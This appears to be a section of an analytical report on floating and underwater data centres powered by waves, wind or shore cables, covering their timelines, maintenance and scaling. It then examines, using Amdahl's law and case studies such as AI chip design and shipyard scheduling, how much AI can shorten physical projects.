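| Way of reaching the site | Wave limit | Share of the year when access is possible |
|---|---|---|
| Crew transfer boat | 1.5–1.8 m | 65% |
| Larger service vessel | 3.2 m | 84% |
| Helicopter | depends on wind and visibility | 91% |

Winter access is worse than the average, and in January the site had up to five days in a row without a usable window. The rates also cover only getting people on board. Replacing a computing module requires a calmer sea, because the module has to be lifted between a moving ship and a moving platform. Offshore rules require the forecast to be calmer still, in case it is wrong.

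A simple model shows why a short job can wait for months. If a share p of days is calm enough, each day is independent and the job needs k calm days in a row, the average time until it is finished is

$$\frac{1-p^k}{(1-p)\,p^k}\ \text{days.}$$

| Calm days | One-day job | Two-day job | Three-day job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 2 days | 4 days | 8 days |
| 30% | 3 days | 14 days | 51 days |
| 20% | 5 days | 30 days | 155 days |

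If 20% of days are calm, a crew that starts waiting in November for a three-day job could expect to finish in April, though the weather would usually improve before then. In practice, calm days tend to come in runs, so long windows are more common than in the model. Bad days also come in runs, which can lengthen the wait even for a one-day job.

Towing a unit to a distant site uses up part of the calm-weather window. Mocean towed its unit 36 nautical miles in nine hours, at about 4 knots. At that speed, a site 500 nautical miles out would take more than five days to reach, longer than a reliable forecast of calm weather often lasts. The helicopters and crew boats that serve wind farms can't make routine trips that far. Mocean says later versions of its planned floating data centre will be able to sail back for maintenance, according to Maritime Journal's *New opportunities at sea*. They wouldn't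 have to wait for a tug, but they would still need a port with enough room.

All the operators in an area get the same calm days, so they want the same tugs, crane ships and quays at the same time. A company can hire a ship for the whole season, but it then also pays for the days the ship sits in port. Small machines are easier to install. Mocean's 38-tonne prototype travelled to Orkney by lorry and ferry, and an inexpensive workboat towed it to the test site, but a machine fifty times as powerful will probably need a bigger boat.

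Facilities with a cable to shore also depend on specialised cable ships. Replacing a failed subsea cable can cost more than $12 million, according to JPT's *Subsea Power From Waves Works in North Sea Test*. Bryson Robertson of the University of Victoria told the Wall Street Journal that laying cables can use up a project's budget before anyone has proved the technology, TechSpot reports. This is one reason most designs for the open ocean have no cable.

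### Uneven power

A wave-powered generator's output rises and falls with every wave, and its average changes with the weather. In its first sea trial, in 2021, Mocean Energy's generator delivered up to 5 kW steadily, with peaks of 30 kW, according to the company's *Blue Horizon Stage 3 Public Lessons Learned Report* (2022). In large waves, high voltage repeatedly triggered a safety system that switched the generator off, so it lost energy when the most was available. An electrical upgrade partway through the trial fixed this.

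Smoothing the power between waves takes little storage. Running 500 kW of computers through a four-second lull takes less than 1 kilowatt-hour (kWh), which can come from supercapacitors, devices that store little energy but charge and discharge quickly. Running the same computers through a calm 24 hours takes 12,000 kWh. At about 150 watt-hours per kilogram, the batteries would weigh 80 tonnes.

Connecting several generators steadies the output, since they don't all meet a wave crest at once. Picano and Niyato cite a fivefold reduction in the variance of the output for large groups. Variance is a squared measure, so the swings shrink by a little more than half. But the generators need cables between them, and a change in the weather still affects the whole group.

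The operator can also slow the computers when the waves are small. If a generator's output follows the power in the waves, it produces about a twelfth as much electricity in 1 m seas as in 3 m seas. Chips make up most of the cost of a data centre, so leaving them idle is expensive. A node that can run its chips only two-thirds of the time needs 50% more of them to do the same total computing, and chips are already scarce. Solar panels can make up some of the lost power, and Mocean plans to combine them with wave power and batteries.

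### Satellite links

Panthalassa's satellite link uses SpaceX's Starlink network, according to GeoGarage (2026). Measurements collected by Picano and Niyato show that such links are usable but uneven. Performance dips about every 15 seconds as the terminal switches satellites, and outages are frequent. A signal's round trip took 96 milliseconds on average off Brazil and more than half a second in the middle of the Indian Ocean.

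Someone asking a chatbot a question would hardly notice a half-second delay. A thousand-word answer takes up about 6 kilobytes, so an upload link of 10 megabits a second could carry around 200 such answers every second, but only two video streams of 5 megabits a second. Mocean's planned data centre, Blue Core, is mainly for inference, according to Aberdeen Renewables' *Mocean Energy targets growing AI data centre market*.

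Training one model across many nodes needs much more communication than sending each node a finished model. A model with 70 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, takes up 140 gigabytes when each is stored in two bytes. Sending that much data at 100 megabits a second takes about three hours, which is acceptable for a finished model because each node needs to receive it only once. In ordinary training, the nodes would have to exchange roughly that much data after every step, so 100,000 steps would take 35 years of transmission.

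Some training methods let each group of processors work alone for hundreds of steps between exchanges. With one exchange every 500 steps, transmission would take 26 days instead of 35 years. But each node would have to hold and train a complete copy of the model. A 30 kW node can power only about 20 H100 GPUs, while Llama 3 was trained on 16,384. Satellite links are therefore too slow for ordinary training across nodes, and the nodes are too small for these other methods to be attractive for large models.

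Laser links could eventually carry far more. A small satellite called TBIRD sent 4.8 terabytes to the ground in a single five-minute pass. A node would have to send data upwards, which is harder because the air distorts the beam at the start of its path. It would also have to keep the laser on target while rolling in the waves. A ship has already tracked satellites this way, but cloud would still block the beam.

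### The record of wave energy

Several companies built working wave-energy machines but then could not raise the money to continue. Pelamis Wave Power in Edinburgh connected a jointed floating machine to the grid off Orkney in 2004 and operated three in Portugal in 2008. It went into administration in 2014. Aquamarine Power, which built a hinged flap for shallow water, followed in 2015. The Australian company Oceanlinx lost a 3,000-tonne machine in 2014 while towing it to its site.

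Some smaller devices have lasted well. CORDIS's *Optimising ocean energy one wave at a time*, *Wave energy converter power take off for the Albany M4* and SPE's *InterMoor Recovers PowerBuoy After Successful North Sea Trial* report these trials:

| Device | Time at sea | Conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MARMOK-A-5 | three winters | waves up to 14 m | availability rose to 90%; some power reached the grid |
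| Albany M4 | six months from late 2024 | significant wave height over 2 m | up to about 2 kW over 20 minutes; gearbox and coupling problems |
| PowerBuoy | seven months | North Sea winter | recovered and towed to port |

Mocean's record is the most relevant to data centres, because the company now wants to put AI servers on similar machines. Its prototype, Blue X, spent 154 days in the sheltered waters of Scapa Flow in 2021. Its second trial was in more exposed water, 5 km east of Orkney. Installation finished on 28 February 2023, and the system operated until March 2024, according to Tethys' *Mocean Renewables Subsea Power Project*. Hussey's *Blue Horizon* gives the length of testing as 13.5 months. The unit charged a battery on the seabed, which powered electronics and an underwater robot.

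TechSpot says the unit generated about 10 kW in this trial, and that its output fell in smaller seas. Ten kilowatts is also the unit's nominal power, so the average may have been lower. The trial is good evidence that a small hinged raft can survive a northern winter. We can infer much less from it about Blue Core, whose units are to produce 500 kW to 1 MW each, 50 to 100 times as much. Even the small machine took more than five years from the start of detailed design, in January 2019, to the end of the second trial.

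The electricity would also be expensive at first. Mocean estimated in 2022 that an early 1 MW machine supplying the grid would produce power at £318 per megawatt-hour, and that a later farm of 100 machines would produce it at £117. At the higher price, powering 1 kW of computers for a year costs about £2,800. The computers themselves cost around $30,000 per kilowatt, or $6,000 a year if they last five years. A company that would otherwise wait years for a grid connection might pay that price for power if the machine keeps running.

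Developers argue that their machines will last at sea because they have removed the parts that usually break. GeoGarage describes Panthalassa's design as having no hinges, flaps or gearboxes and few exposed components. Water circulates inside the hull and drives the generator. The vessel also has no mooring or cable to shore that could break. Mocean is simplifying its machine too. Its Blue X used a gearbox, which McNatt said needed special care, and the successor will instead have a generator that turns at the speed of the hinge.

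The argument is sound for gearboxes and moorings, which caused trouble in several of these trials. It doesn't cover the heat exchanger or the hull, which still has a splash zone and welds that bend with every wave. It also doesn't cover electrical faults. In Mocean's 2021 trial, a faulty battery charger stopped the unit from generating for about two weeks, 9% of its time at sea. The crew were isolating because of COVID-19 and couldn't reach it. The unit had no cable to supply backup power, so the transmitter that reported its position to passing ships also shut down.

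## Data centres at sea: what has been built and how long it took

Shanghai HiCloud Technology, a Chinese company, built a data centre on the seabed in eleven months. It put servers in sealed vessels and ran a cable to them, much as Microsoft had done with Project Natick. Panthalassa has worked on wave-powered machines since 2016 and still had no data centre in the ocean in early December 2026. It has to make wave power, propulsion, computing and satellite communication work together on a new kind of vessel.

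Most other projects at sea are at an earlier stage than their announcements suggest. Some have only a concept approval, meaning an outside body has reviewed the idea on paper. Others have a prototype, which may have spent only a few weeks in the water. Very few serve paying customers.

### Panthalassa

Garth Sheldon-Coulson and Brian Moffat founded Panthalassa to use renewable energy at sea for computing and making clean fuels. Sheldon-Coulson says in The Daily Herald's *That mysterious floating object near Everett?* (2024) that the first four to five years were pure research and development. The company tested its first prototype, Ocean-1, in 2021 in the Strait of Juan de Fuca, between Washington State and Canada. It started making prototypes in Vancouver, Washington, in 2022, according to KNKX.

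Ocean-2 was 200 feet (61 m) long, with a rounded top about 30 feet (9 m) across. My Everett News reports that Panthalassa ran it for one day in late January 2024 at Everett, north of Seattle. The company then ran it for three weeks in February. PRIMRE's *Ocean-2 Puget Sound Trial*, an entry in the US Department of Energy's database of marine energy projects, describes the February trial as a test of power generation, satellite communication and other systems. The entry lists the site as a constricted channel, not open ocean. Panthalassa also tested a prototype called Wavehopper around this time.

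Three weeks is long enough to show that the machine generates power and can communicate, but too short to show much about wear. With a wave every 8 seconds, Ocean-2 went through about 240,000 cycles in 22 days, roughly 1% of what a node would experience in five years.

Ocean-3 was already in development when Ocean-2 came back to the dock. In April 2026 CBS News paraphrased Sheldon-Coulson, the company's chief executive, as saying that he expected the Ocean-3 units to be operating offshore by around August. Panthalassa (2026) gave no month in its written announcement on 4 May, when it said that it would deploy the Ocean-3 pilot series in the northern Pacific "in 2026" and begin commercial deployments in 2027.

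A lack of money was not obviously the obstacle. The company raised $140 million in May and another $225 million to $250 million later in the year (reports differ). In early November it unveiled the Vancouver factory, in a building that was once part of a wartime shipyard. Workers there will roll steel plate into shape and robots will weld it. The finished nodes will travel down the Columbia River to the sea.

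Ocean 3 had still not launched in early December. It had just arrived in Everett by tug and barge and was having final checks, according to the Wall Street Journal story in Hindustan Times. If it goes to sea before the end of the month, Panthalassa will have met its written target of 2026 but missed its chief executive's date by about four months. The story gives no reason for the delay. A chip shortage is an unlikely cause, since 30 kW can power only about 20 large GPUs.

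Reports differ on the vessel's size. The Journal gives 170 feet (52 m) by 25 feet (7.6 m). TechSpot gives 278 feet for Panthalassa's units, or about 85 metres. The 85-metre figure appeared in May in TechRadar's *'We're now ready'* and in Slashdot's *Silicon Valley Bets $200 Million On AI Data Centers* (2026), which credits it to the Financial Times. Panthalassa's May announcement gives no length.

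The company may have shortened the design after May, or the 85 metres may refer to a later unit in the series. The better figure for the vessel at Everett is 170 feet, because the Journal was describing the finished vessel. That would make Ocean 3 shorter and narrower than Ocean-2.

### From 30 kW to 200 kW

The first commercial model is to be Ocean 4, which Panthalassa plans for 2027 and which would generate about 200 kW. Making it will take more than a longer production run of Ocean 3. As the hull rises and falls, the waves force seawater up a pipe into a pressurised reservoir near the top, and the water then runs out through a turbine, as in a hydroelectric dam. The power of such a turbine is

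$$P = \eta\, \rho\, g\, Q\, h$$

where η is the efficiency, ρ the density of seawater, g the acceleration due to gravity, Q the volume of water passing through each second and h the height the water falls, or the equivalent in pressure. Panthalassa hasn't published the last two. If the height were 10 m and the efficiency 80%, 30 kW would take 0.37 cubic metres of water a second and 200 kW would take 2.5. Ocean 4 has to move almost seven times as much water, or put it under more pressure.

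That energy has to come from the waves. In good generating conditions, waves carry 35 kW per metre of wave front, so about 270 kW crosses a strip as wide as Ocean 3. Its stated output is 11% of that power. To produce 200 kW, a hull of the same width would need an output equal to 75% of that power. This isn't impossible, because a buoy can absorb energy from a strip wider than itself, but a bigger hull, rougher seas or a much more efficient machine seems more likely.

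Panthalassa will also have little time to learn from Ocean 3. If the pilot launches in December 2026 and the company deploys Ocean 4 in December 2027, Ocean 3 will have spent at most a year at sea by then. The useful period is shorter, because workers have to cut the steel for Ocean 4 before it is deployed. Panthalassa plans to launch several units over the next year, which will produce more data on early faults but none on faults that appear in the third year at sea.

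### What a drifting node avoids

A node that makes its own power needs no grid connection, and at 200 kW it can use ordinary low-voltage equipment instead of a large power transformer. For many data centres on land, the grid connection and the transformer take the longest to get. The Journal adds that a node with no anchor or cable avoids permitting and the cost of drilling offshore. Mike Schroepfer, a former chief technology officer of Meta whose fund has invested in Panthalassa, told the paper that the supply chain is largely steel.

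In exchange, the company has to develop a wave-energy machine that survives storms, which few such machines have done for long, and send a ship hundreds of miles when something breaks. It also depends on a satellite network it doesn't own.

Panthalassa plans to sell tokens, the small pieces of text that a model produces, on spot markets at the current price. This suits an uneven power supply because the company needn't promise any customer a fixed amount of computing. It also means no customer has committed to buy the output before the company builds the vessels, and the price could fall in the meantime.

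### The Shanghai underwater data centre

Beijing Highlander Digital Technology, a maker of marine electronics, set up HiCloud in 2020. HiCloud's first site, off the island of Hainan, opened in 2023 and has since gone from a pilot to a commercial service, according to Data Center Frontier. The Shanghai project followed in the Lingang Special Area on the city's coast.

| Date | Shanghai project | Months since launch |
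|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Launch | 0 |
| October 2025 | Construction complete | 4 |
| February 2026 | Testing | 8 |
| May 2026 | Full commercial operation | 11 |

Seven of the eleven months between June 2025 and full operation at Shanghai came after construction was complete. Epoch AI assumes a shorter gap of 150 days for data centres on land, but it measures from a finished roof to first operation, which comes before full operation. Putting the computers in sealed, factory-made modules evidently didn't make connection and testing quick. The eleven months exclude any planning, permitting and ordering before June 2025. HiCloud took about six years from its founding to reach full operation at Shanghai, including its work at Hainan.

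Reports put the investment at about US$226 million for 24 MW of capacity, or $9.4 million per megawatt. Epoch AI estimates that a megawatt of AI servers on land costs $44 million, including $30 million for computing hardware. The reported investment may be lower because it excludes most of the computers, which customers often own themselves, or because the computers are much cheaper than the newest AI chips. Building on the seabed is unlikely to account for such a large difference.

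The 24 MW figure is the designed capacity, the largest load that the power and cooling equipment should support. The servers may draw much less, because a data centre can operate for years with some of its racks empty. The developer built the Shanghai project in phases, beginning with a 2.3 MW demonstration and expanding to 24 MW. The reports of full operation in May give the 24 MW figure but not the number of servers running. The load in use could be anything from around 2 MW to over 20 MW, so the project is weak evidence that anyone is running 24 MW of computers under the sea.

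The overhead makes a smaller difference. HiCloud claims a power usage effectiveness of about 1.15, so if the 24 MW covers the whole facility, the computers can use about 21 MW. HiCloud also claims to use 22.8% less electricity, which implies a comparison with a data centre at about 1.49, far less efficient than the best on land.

Electricity comes from an offshore wind farm through submarine cables, which also carry the data. Wind farms produce little in calm weather, and a data centre with paying customers can't switch off whenever the wind drops, so HiCloud must have another source, presumably the Shanghai grid. Data Center Frontier doesn't say what share of the electricity that source supplies.

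The users reportedly include China Telecom, a state-owned telephone company. The underwater modules contain GPU servers for labelling data and developing Chinese language models, which is closer to AI work than anything Natick ran. These reports don't show how well GPUs last under water, because they don't give HiCloud's failure counts and the servers had been in full operation for only about half a year by December.

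The main saving at the Shanghai data centre was land. Its developer claims that it uses over 90% less land and no fresh water. A seabed site still depends on most of the electrical supply chain, because it needs cables, switchgear and a power connection. Connecting to a wind farm can shorten the wait for a grid connection if the farm already exists. Building on the seabed adds pressure vessels, cable laying and lifting operations to the project.

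Building at sea may also add an environmental review. A 24 MW data centre gives off enough heat to warm about six cubic metres of seawater by 1°C every second. The effect is small in a strong current, but according to Data Center Frontier, putting hundreds of megawatts in one place is likely to attract more scrutiny. Data centres on land can also use seawater, so seawater cooling alone is not a reason to build at sea. One at Sines, in Portugal, pumps water from the Atlantic to cool its servers and then returns it (Fortune, 2026).

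Other seabed projects are still plans. Ulsan, in South Korea, began planning one in 2025 for more than 100,000 servers. If each drew 280 watts, as Natick's did, 100,000 servers would need 28 MW, only slightly more than Shanghai's stated capacity. Eight-GPU servers at 12 kW each would need 1.2 GW, so the number of servers is a very poor guide to the size of the project. The American company DeepGreen wants to run underwater data centres on tidal power in Maine and Alaska. It has applied for federal permits to study the sites, but these would not allow it to build there.

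### Barges and ships in port

Floating data centres in port are an older idea, and the simplest have already had customers. Nautilus Data Technologies, an American company, tested a barge in 2015 and opened a data centre of roughly 7 MW on another in Stockton, California, in 2021. The move from test to service took six years, even though the barge is moored in a sheltered river port and draws power from the shore. In 2007, Google applied for a patent on a floating data centre powered by waves, but never built it.

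Newer projects are less advanced. On 25 March 2026 the shipping company NYK Line, the city of Yokohama and three partners began running a prototype containerised data centre on a small floating platform at one of the city's piers, where technicians can walk to it. They will test until around March 2027 how well the equipment resists salt and vibration, and how well they can manage power from solar panels and batteries.

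Mitsui O.S.K. Lines, another Japanese shipping company, signed a memorandum of understanding with Hitachi and Hitachi Systems the same month. The three companies intend to turn second-hand ships into data centres, which could start operating in 2027 at the earliest. First they will check whether there is demand, settle the specifications and study the business case. A memorandum of understanding normally doesn't commit anyone to build anything.

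Converting a ship avoids building a hull, just as xAI avoided constructing a new building shell in Memphis. But a ship moored in port has to get its electricity from the shore, with the usual wait for a grid connection, or from a second ship carrying a power plant. The second ship needs generators and fuel, and any gas turbines it uses come from the same few factories that make turbines for use on land.

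The Singaporean shipbuilder Seatrium has designed a 30 MW barge with its own power plant and six computing modules of 5 MW each. The barge would stay at a jetty and could not move under its own power. According to Offshore, Bureau Veritas, which checks ships against technical rules, has given the design an Approval in Principle. This usually means reviewers found no fundamental obstacle in the concept. Bureau Veritas still has to approve the detailed drawings and inspect construction, and Seatrium needs a customer to order the barge. Seatrium is also working on designs of 100 MW and more.

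All of these would save land, and a barge can be built in a shipyard while the owner is still looking for a berth. They still need chips, power equipment and a data connection. They also need quay space, which may be as scarce in crowded ports as land is in crowded cities. Their big advantage over other data centres at sea is that they are easy to repair.

### Floating wind turbines with computers inside

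San Francisco company Aikido Technologies plans to put data centres inside the steel bases of floating wind turbines. Each platform would carry a 15–18 MW turbine, batteries and 10–12 MW of computers in three halls. ITPro's *‘Panthalassa has opened the ocean frontier’* reports that a 100 kW unit was due in the North Sea off Norway by the end of 2026, with a full-sized one off Britain in 2028. Aikido has identified a British site, but engineering work and commercial negotiations were still under way in March, according to w.media's *Aikido unveils AO60DC floating offshore AI compute and wind platform* (2026).

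Aikido's step from prototype to commercial platform is larger than Panthalassa's, as computing power would rise at least a hundredfold in about two years. Aikido argues that only the combination is new, because oil companies and floating wind developers have used this kind of platform for more than 25 years. That argument is fair for the hull but weaker for the data halls, because nobody has yet run one on a platform that pitches and rolls in the open North Sea.

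Aikido's design also depends on the grid. If the turbine averages half its maximum power, which would be good for an offshore site, it will produce 7.5–9 MW. The computers and their cooling need 10.8–13 MW at the efficiency the company expects, so about 30% of the electricity would have to come from elsewhere. Aikido plans to use the grid mainly in summer and when demand from the computers is high, and to charge the batteries before the grid comes under strain. A utility may connect such a customer sooner, because it can ask the customer to stop drawing power during a shortage.

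The platforms also need large turbines, moorings and cables. w.media repeats Aikido's claim that service vessels from the wind industry could respond about as fast as technicians on land. That is doubtful, because an ordinary crew boat can reach a North Sea wind farm on only about 65% of days. Aikido's better answer is to keep staff on board for several days at a time.

### How the timelines compare

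Companies rarely say when they began designing, so the table dates each project from its first public plan or, where nothing better is available, from the year the company was founded. This makes the newer projects look faster than they are. The table includes Blue Core, Mocean's planned data centre, because it builds on the wave machine the company tested through a Scottish winter.

| Project | First design | First prototype | First service | Power | Status in late 2026 |
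|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panthalassa | founded 2016 | 2021 | planned for 2027 | 30 kW (Ocean 3), 200 kW (Ocean 4) | prototype |
| HiCloud, Shanghai | founded 2020 | Hainan, 2023 | May 2026 | 24 MW stated, load in use unknown | paying service |
| Yokohama platform | not known | March 2026 | none planned so far | small | prototype |
| Aikido | public plan, March 2026 | due by end of 2026, 100 kW | planned for 2028 | 10–12 MW of computers | prototype in development |
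| Mitsui O.S.K. Lines | agreement, March 2026 | none announced | 2027 or later | not stated | study |
| Seatrium | concept approval, 2026 | none announced | no date | 30 MW | concept approval |
| Mocean, Blue Core | wave machine, 2019 | wave machine, 2021 | planned from 2030 | 500 kW–1 MW | concept |

HiCloud took about six years from its founding to full operation at Shanghai, and Nautilus took about six from its first barge to a working data centre. Panthalassa will have taken 11 years if it keeps to its plan, and Mocean about the same. Two finished projects are too few to calculate a typical time, but the companies that took their power through a cable finished first, as we would expect if the generator is the hard part.

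Some plans are at an even earlier stage than those in the table. In October 2026 Ocean Power Technologies, which makes the PowerBuoy, signed a nonbinding letter of intent with Stratum Holdings to explore whether the buoys could power Stratum's AI equipment.

### How many units make a gigawatt

Dividing a gigawatt by the power of one unit shows how many the builders at sea would need to match a single large campus on land:

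| Unit | Power of one unit | Units for 1 GW |
|---|---|---|
| Panthalassa, Ocean 3 | 30 kW | about 33,000 |
| Panthalassa, Ocean 4 | 200 kW | 5,000 |
| Mocean, Blue Core | 500 kW–1 MW | 1,000–2,000 |
| Aikido platform | 10–12 MW | 84–100 |
| Shanghai data centre | 24 MW | 42 |
| Seatrium barge | 30 MW | 34 |

These counts are optimistic for wave power because they assume that every unit always delivers its stated output. If Ocean 4 averaged 100 kW over the year, a gigawatt would take 10,000 of them.

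A factory that finished one Ocean 4 a week would need 96 years to build the fleet of 5,000. To do it in five years, Panthalassa would have to finish 1,000 a year, or about 19 a week. If each node also lasts only five years, the factories would have to keep up that rate indefinitely to replace the old ones. The shipyard that once occupied the Vancouver site built more than 140 ships during the Second World War. Those ships were far larger than a node, so the comparison is loose, but 1,000 steel vessels a year would still be an unusual rate for any yard. This is presumably why the company wants a factory design that it can copy around the world.

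Crews then have to tow the vessels out to sea. A thousand a year is almost three a day, or five or six on each calm day if the weather allowed towing only half the time. Repairs add to the traffic. If every node returned to port once every two years, 5,000 nodes would make 2,500 visits a year, each needing a berth and a crew.

Small units have an advantage early on. Panthalassa can build a few, find the faults and change the next ones, while Aikido has to commit to a 10 MW platform before it learns how one behaves. Cameron McNatt, Mocean's chief executive, argues that a single unit and a farm of a thousand use the same building block, and that operators can remove one for maintenance without disturbing the others. He is right about the flexibility, but operators of a thousand units would also have to maintain a thousand hulls, cooling systems and satellite terminals.

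McNatt has set targets of one gigawatt within five years and ten within a decade. If the five years began in late 2026, the first target would fall due in late 2031. Mocean expects early commercial deployments from 2030, so to meet it the company would have to build 1,000 to 2,000 units in its first two years of commercial deployment, more than ten times as many as any company in the table has built.

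### The chips are the same

A gigawatt of servers contains about $30 billion of computing hardware, whether it is on land or spread over 5,000 Ocean 4 vessels. Each vessel would carry around $6 million of hardware, and its 200 kW would be enough for about 130 H100s, at 12 kW for every eight GPUs.

The tight GPU market hardly matters for a prototype, because a startup can still find 20 or even 130 GPUs. Super Micro Computer, which makes servers, is one of Panthalassa's investors, but it doesn't make the processors or the memory, so it can't spare a whole fleet the wait for them. At a gigawatt, Panthalassa would need roughly 670,000 H100s or their equivalent and would be bidding against the largest cloud companies for every module.

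Working at sea can increase the number of chips needed. In the earlier example, a sealed node that loses 5% of its servers a year had an average capacity of 88% over five years, so it would need about 14% more chips to deliver the same computing as a fully repaired data centre. Idle time in calm weather increases the number further.

The same amount of memory can do more useful work on land than at sea, if the land site has power. But a chip that would otherwise spend two years in a warehouse waiting for a transformer would do more work at sea. The case for building at sea therefore depends on power being scarcer than chips. In 2026 both are scarce, but buyers with a grid connection are still taking all the memory that manufacturers can make.

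## How much time AI can save on physical projects

AI systems can now do in days some engineering work that used to take a team months. This alone doesn't speed up the whole project nearly as much, because most of the time is spent on manufacturing, construction and work at sea. To save more time, AI would have to shorten those steps too.

### Amdahl's law for schedules

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a calculation can't save more time than that part took. The same is true of projects. If AI speeds up a share p of the critical path by a factor s,

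$$\frac{\text{new time}}{\text{old time}} = (1-p) + \frac{p}{s}$$

Suppose a project takes 24 months, including 6 months of design, so p is 0.25. Designing ten times faster cuts the total to 0.775 of the original, or 18.6 months. Instant design would cut it to 18 months, saving less than three more weeks.

| Share of the 24 months that AI speeds up | Ten times faster | Instant |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 18.6 months | 18 months |
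| 50% | 13.2 months | 12 months |
| 75% | 7.8 months | 6 months |
| 90% | 4.6 months | 2.4 months |

Speeding up more of the project usually helps more than speeding up the same part further. Just doubling the speed of half the project would also cut the total to 18 months.

Only work on the critical path counts towards p, and once AI has shortened that path, a different chain of steps may become the longest.

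*Design Conductor* (2026) describes an AI agent that designs processors, and cites Amdahl's law to explain why such agents must handle every stage up to a factory-ready layout. If an agent only wrote the circuit description, engineers would still have to wait for all the other stages.

### Time saved on tasks and on projects

The first version of that agent took about 12 hours to design a simple processor that can run the Linux operating system. It needed a very precise specification and had trouble getting signals to arrive within each clock cycle. Its successor went from concept to layout for an AI inference chip in 80 hours, according to *Design Conductor 2.0* (2026). By comparison, bringing a new leading-edge chip to market takes hundreds of engineers 18 to 36 months and costs well over $400 million.

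That comparison overstates how much time the agent saves, because the 18 to 36 months cover everything until the product is on sale, while the 80 hours only cover the work up to a layout. Making an AI chip module takes another five to six months, and cutting the 80 hours to 8 would save only three days. Companies also have good reason to keep checking designs slowly. One tape-out can cost tens of millions of dollars, and verification often accounts for more than half of the total spending on a chip.

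OpenAI's Jalapeño is a better test because the chip exists. Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, told Tom's Hardware in *‘This is how AI should be used’* that a chip usually takes 18 to 24 months to go from first circuit description to tape-out. Jalapeño took nine. The whole project, up to the planned first deployment, takes about 22 months, and would have taken 31 to 37 if the design stage had been the usual length. The design stage was therefore 50–63% shorter than usual, and the whole project about 30–40% shorter.

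Even that probably gives AI too much credit. OpenAI attributes only part of the speed to AI, according to TechCentral's *OpenAI and Broadcom build a chip to rival Nvidia's Blackwell*, and Ho repeatedly stressed how good the engineers were. He also says the team began working with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in November 2025. Chips were running by May 2026, so if the November date is right, the team can't have used Codex for the whole nine months, although OpenAI had used an earlier model since early 2025.

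The chip also needed another round of manufacturing, and the revised version reportedly does up to 25% more work per watt than the first. OpenAI expected only small deployments in late 2026 and a broader rollout in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI helped AMD improve its upcoming flagship GPU design by 14% PPA*. The next generation is reportedly due in 2028, according to HotHardware. Designing a chip in nine months evidently doesn't mean a new one reaches data centres every nine months, though OpenAI may have commercial reasons for the gap between generations.

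The US Navy's figures show an even bigger difference between a task and a project. The Navy is introducing Ship OS, a set of planning tools from the software company Palantir, at shipyards and their suppliers. It says that in a pilot at the submarine builder General Dynamics Electric Boat, the time to plan a schedule fell from 160 hours of manual work to under 10 minutes, which is nearly a thousand times faster. Another yard cut its reviews of materials from weeks to under an hour. But 160 hours is four working weeks for one person, and a submarine takes years to build.

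These tools could save more than the four weeks. When a part arrives late, planners can rerun a ten-minute schedule the same morning and move the welders to another section, which isn't practical when scheduling takes 160 hours. This only helps if there is another section to work on, because a better schedule doesn't produce missing parts such as valves. The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Navy Hires Palantir to Reorganize Shipbuilding Supply Chain with AI* identifies the overstressed submarine supply chain as the most pressing need.

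Mike Gallagher, who leads Palantir's defence work, told Breaking Defense (2025) that the company has two years to prove the value of Ship OS. After that, the shipbuilders and suppliers are supposed to pay for it. Whether they do will be better evidence of its value than the pilot, but delivery dates would be better evidence than either.

### Changing the physical steps

AI can also work on the parts of a project that Amdahl's law holds fixed, even where it can't make a machine run faster or a chemical reaction finish sooner.

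AI can save more time on a physical project by getting the design right in fewer rounds than by doing the engineering faster. Suppose a component goes through three rounds of design, each with one month of engineering and four months of making and testing. That takes 15 months. Instant engineering would reduce it to 12 months, while getting the design right in two rounds, at the original engineering speed, would reduce it to 10.

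AI can also get more output from the same factory without speeding up any step. OpenAI's models made circuits smaller, and smaller dies have fewer defects. If a designer could cut the area of the entire 8-square-centimetre die in the earlier yield example by 10%, the Poisson formula gives about 20% more working dies per wafer, because 11% more dies would fit and the yield would rise from 45% to 49%. In 2026, however, most of the extra dies would have to wait for memory.

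With AI, it would take less work to design for several models of a scarce part, as the New Mexico plan did with turbines. Better software can also sometimes remove the need for better hardware. For example, robots have done precise work with simple grippers instead of complicated mechanical hands.

Running steps in parallel also saves time. If AI can predict the weight and cooling needs of the computers well enough, the yard can start on the hull before the final drawings are ready, with less risk of having to rebuild it. But workers still have to finish welding the hull before it can go to sea.

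Simulation can replace some tests, mostly where engineers already understand the physics. Tests are harder to replace in chip factories. In *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*, an engineer who builds AI models for one of Samsung's American factories explains that a change at step 50 of the process may cause a defect at step 350. Some faults appear only when a factory processes a thousand wafers a day, and sometimes no sensor picks up the signal that an AI system would need. Engineers therefore still have to learn from real wafers.

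The engineer imagines that artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that does all digital office work at ten times human speed, arrives tomorrow. It would analyse defects, plan construction and train technicians much faster, but concrete would still take about a month to reach full strength. New equipment would still have to run for weeks or months to reveal faults that develop slowly, and one of ASML's most advanced lithography machines would still take seven to nine months to assemble and set up in the factory. Humanoid robots wouldn't add much, because advanced chip factories are already automated apart from maintenance and repair.

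On this basis, the engineer expects growth in advanced chip capacity to rise from 14% a year to between 16.8% and 18.2% over the next two to three years. At the top of that range, capacity would double in about 4.1 years instead of 5.3.

The list of slow steps is more convincing than the percentages. The engineer calls the 20–30% increase in the growth rate "ultimately a guess", and the essay gives ASML's output as about 65 machines a quarter in one place and 65 a year in another. The estimate also largely leaves out the effect of investment. Demand alone has already made TSMC's packaging capacity grow much faster than the estimate. If AGI made chips far more valuable, investors would pay for many more factories at once, which would raise output without making each factory quicker to build.

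The engineer also says it would disprove the estimate if, for example, ASML went from 65 machines a year to more than 200 within two years, or concrete reached full strength in hours instead of weeks.

### The argument for an industrial explosion

Some researchers expect AI to remove a larger limit, the number of people available to build things. Robots could build more robots and factories, so physical production would grow faster as it got bigger. Davidson and Hadshar describe three stages of this process in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they call a rough research note.

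In the first stage Davidson and Hadshar describe, AI directs human workers. Workers might wear cameras and microphones so that AI can follow their work and advise them, while other AI systems reorganise whole factories. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that better work by individuals could double output, better-run firms could triple it, and office workers moving into manual jobs could double it again. Together, these changes could raise output about tenfold.

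This multiplication probably counts some gains twice, since well-run firms are productive partly because their workers are. Achieving the combined gain would also require enough machines and materials to support it. If a welding robot already runs all day, giving its operator better advice won't increase its output tenfold.

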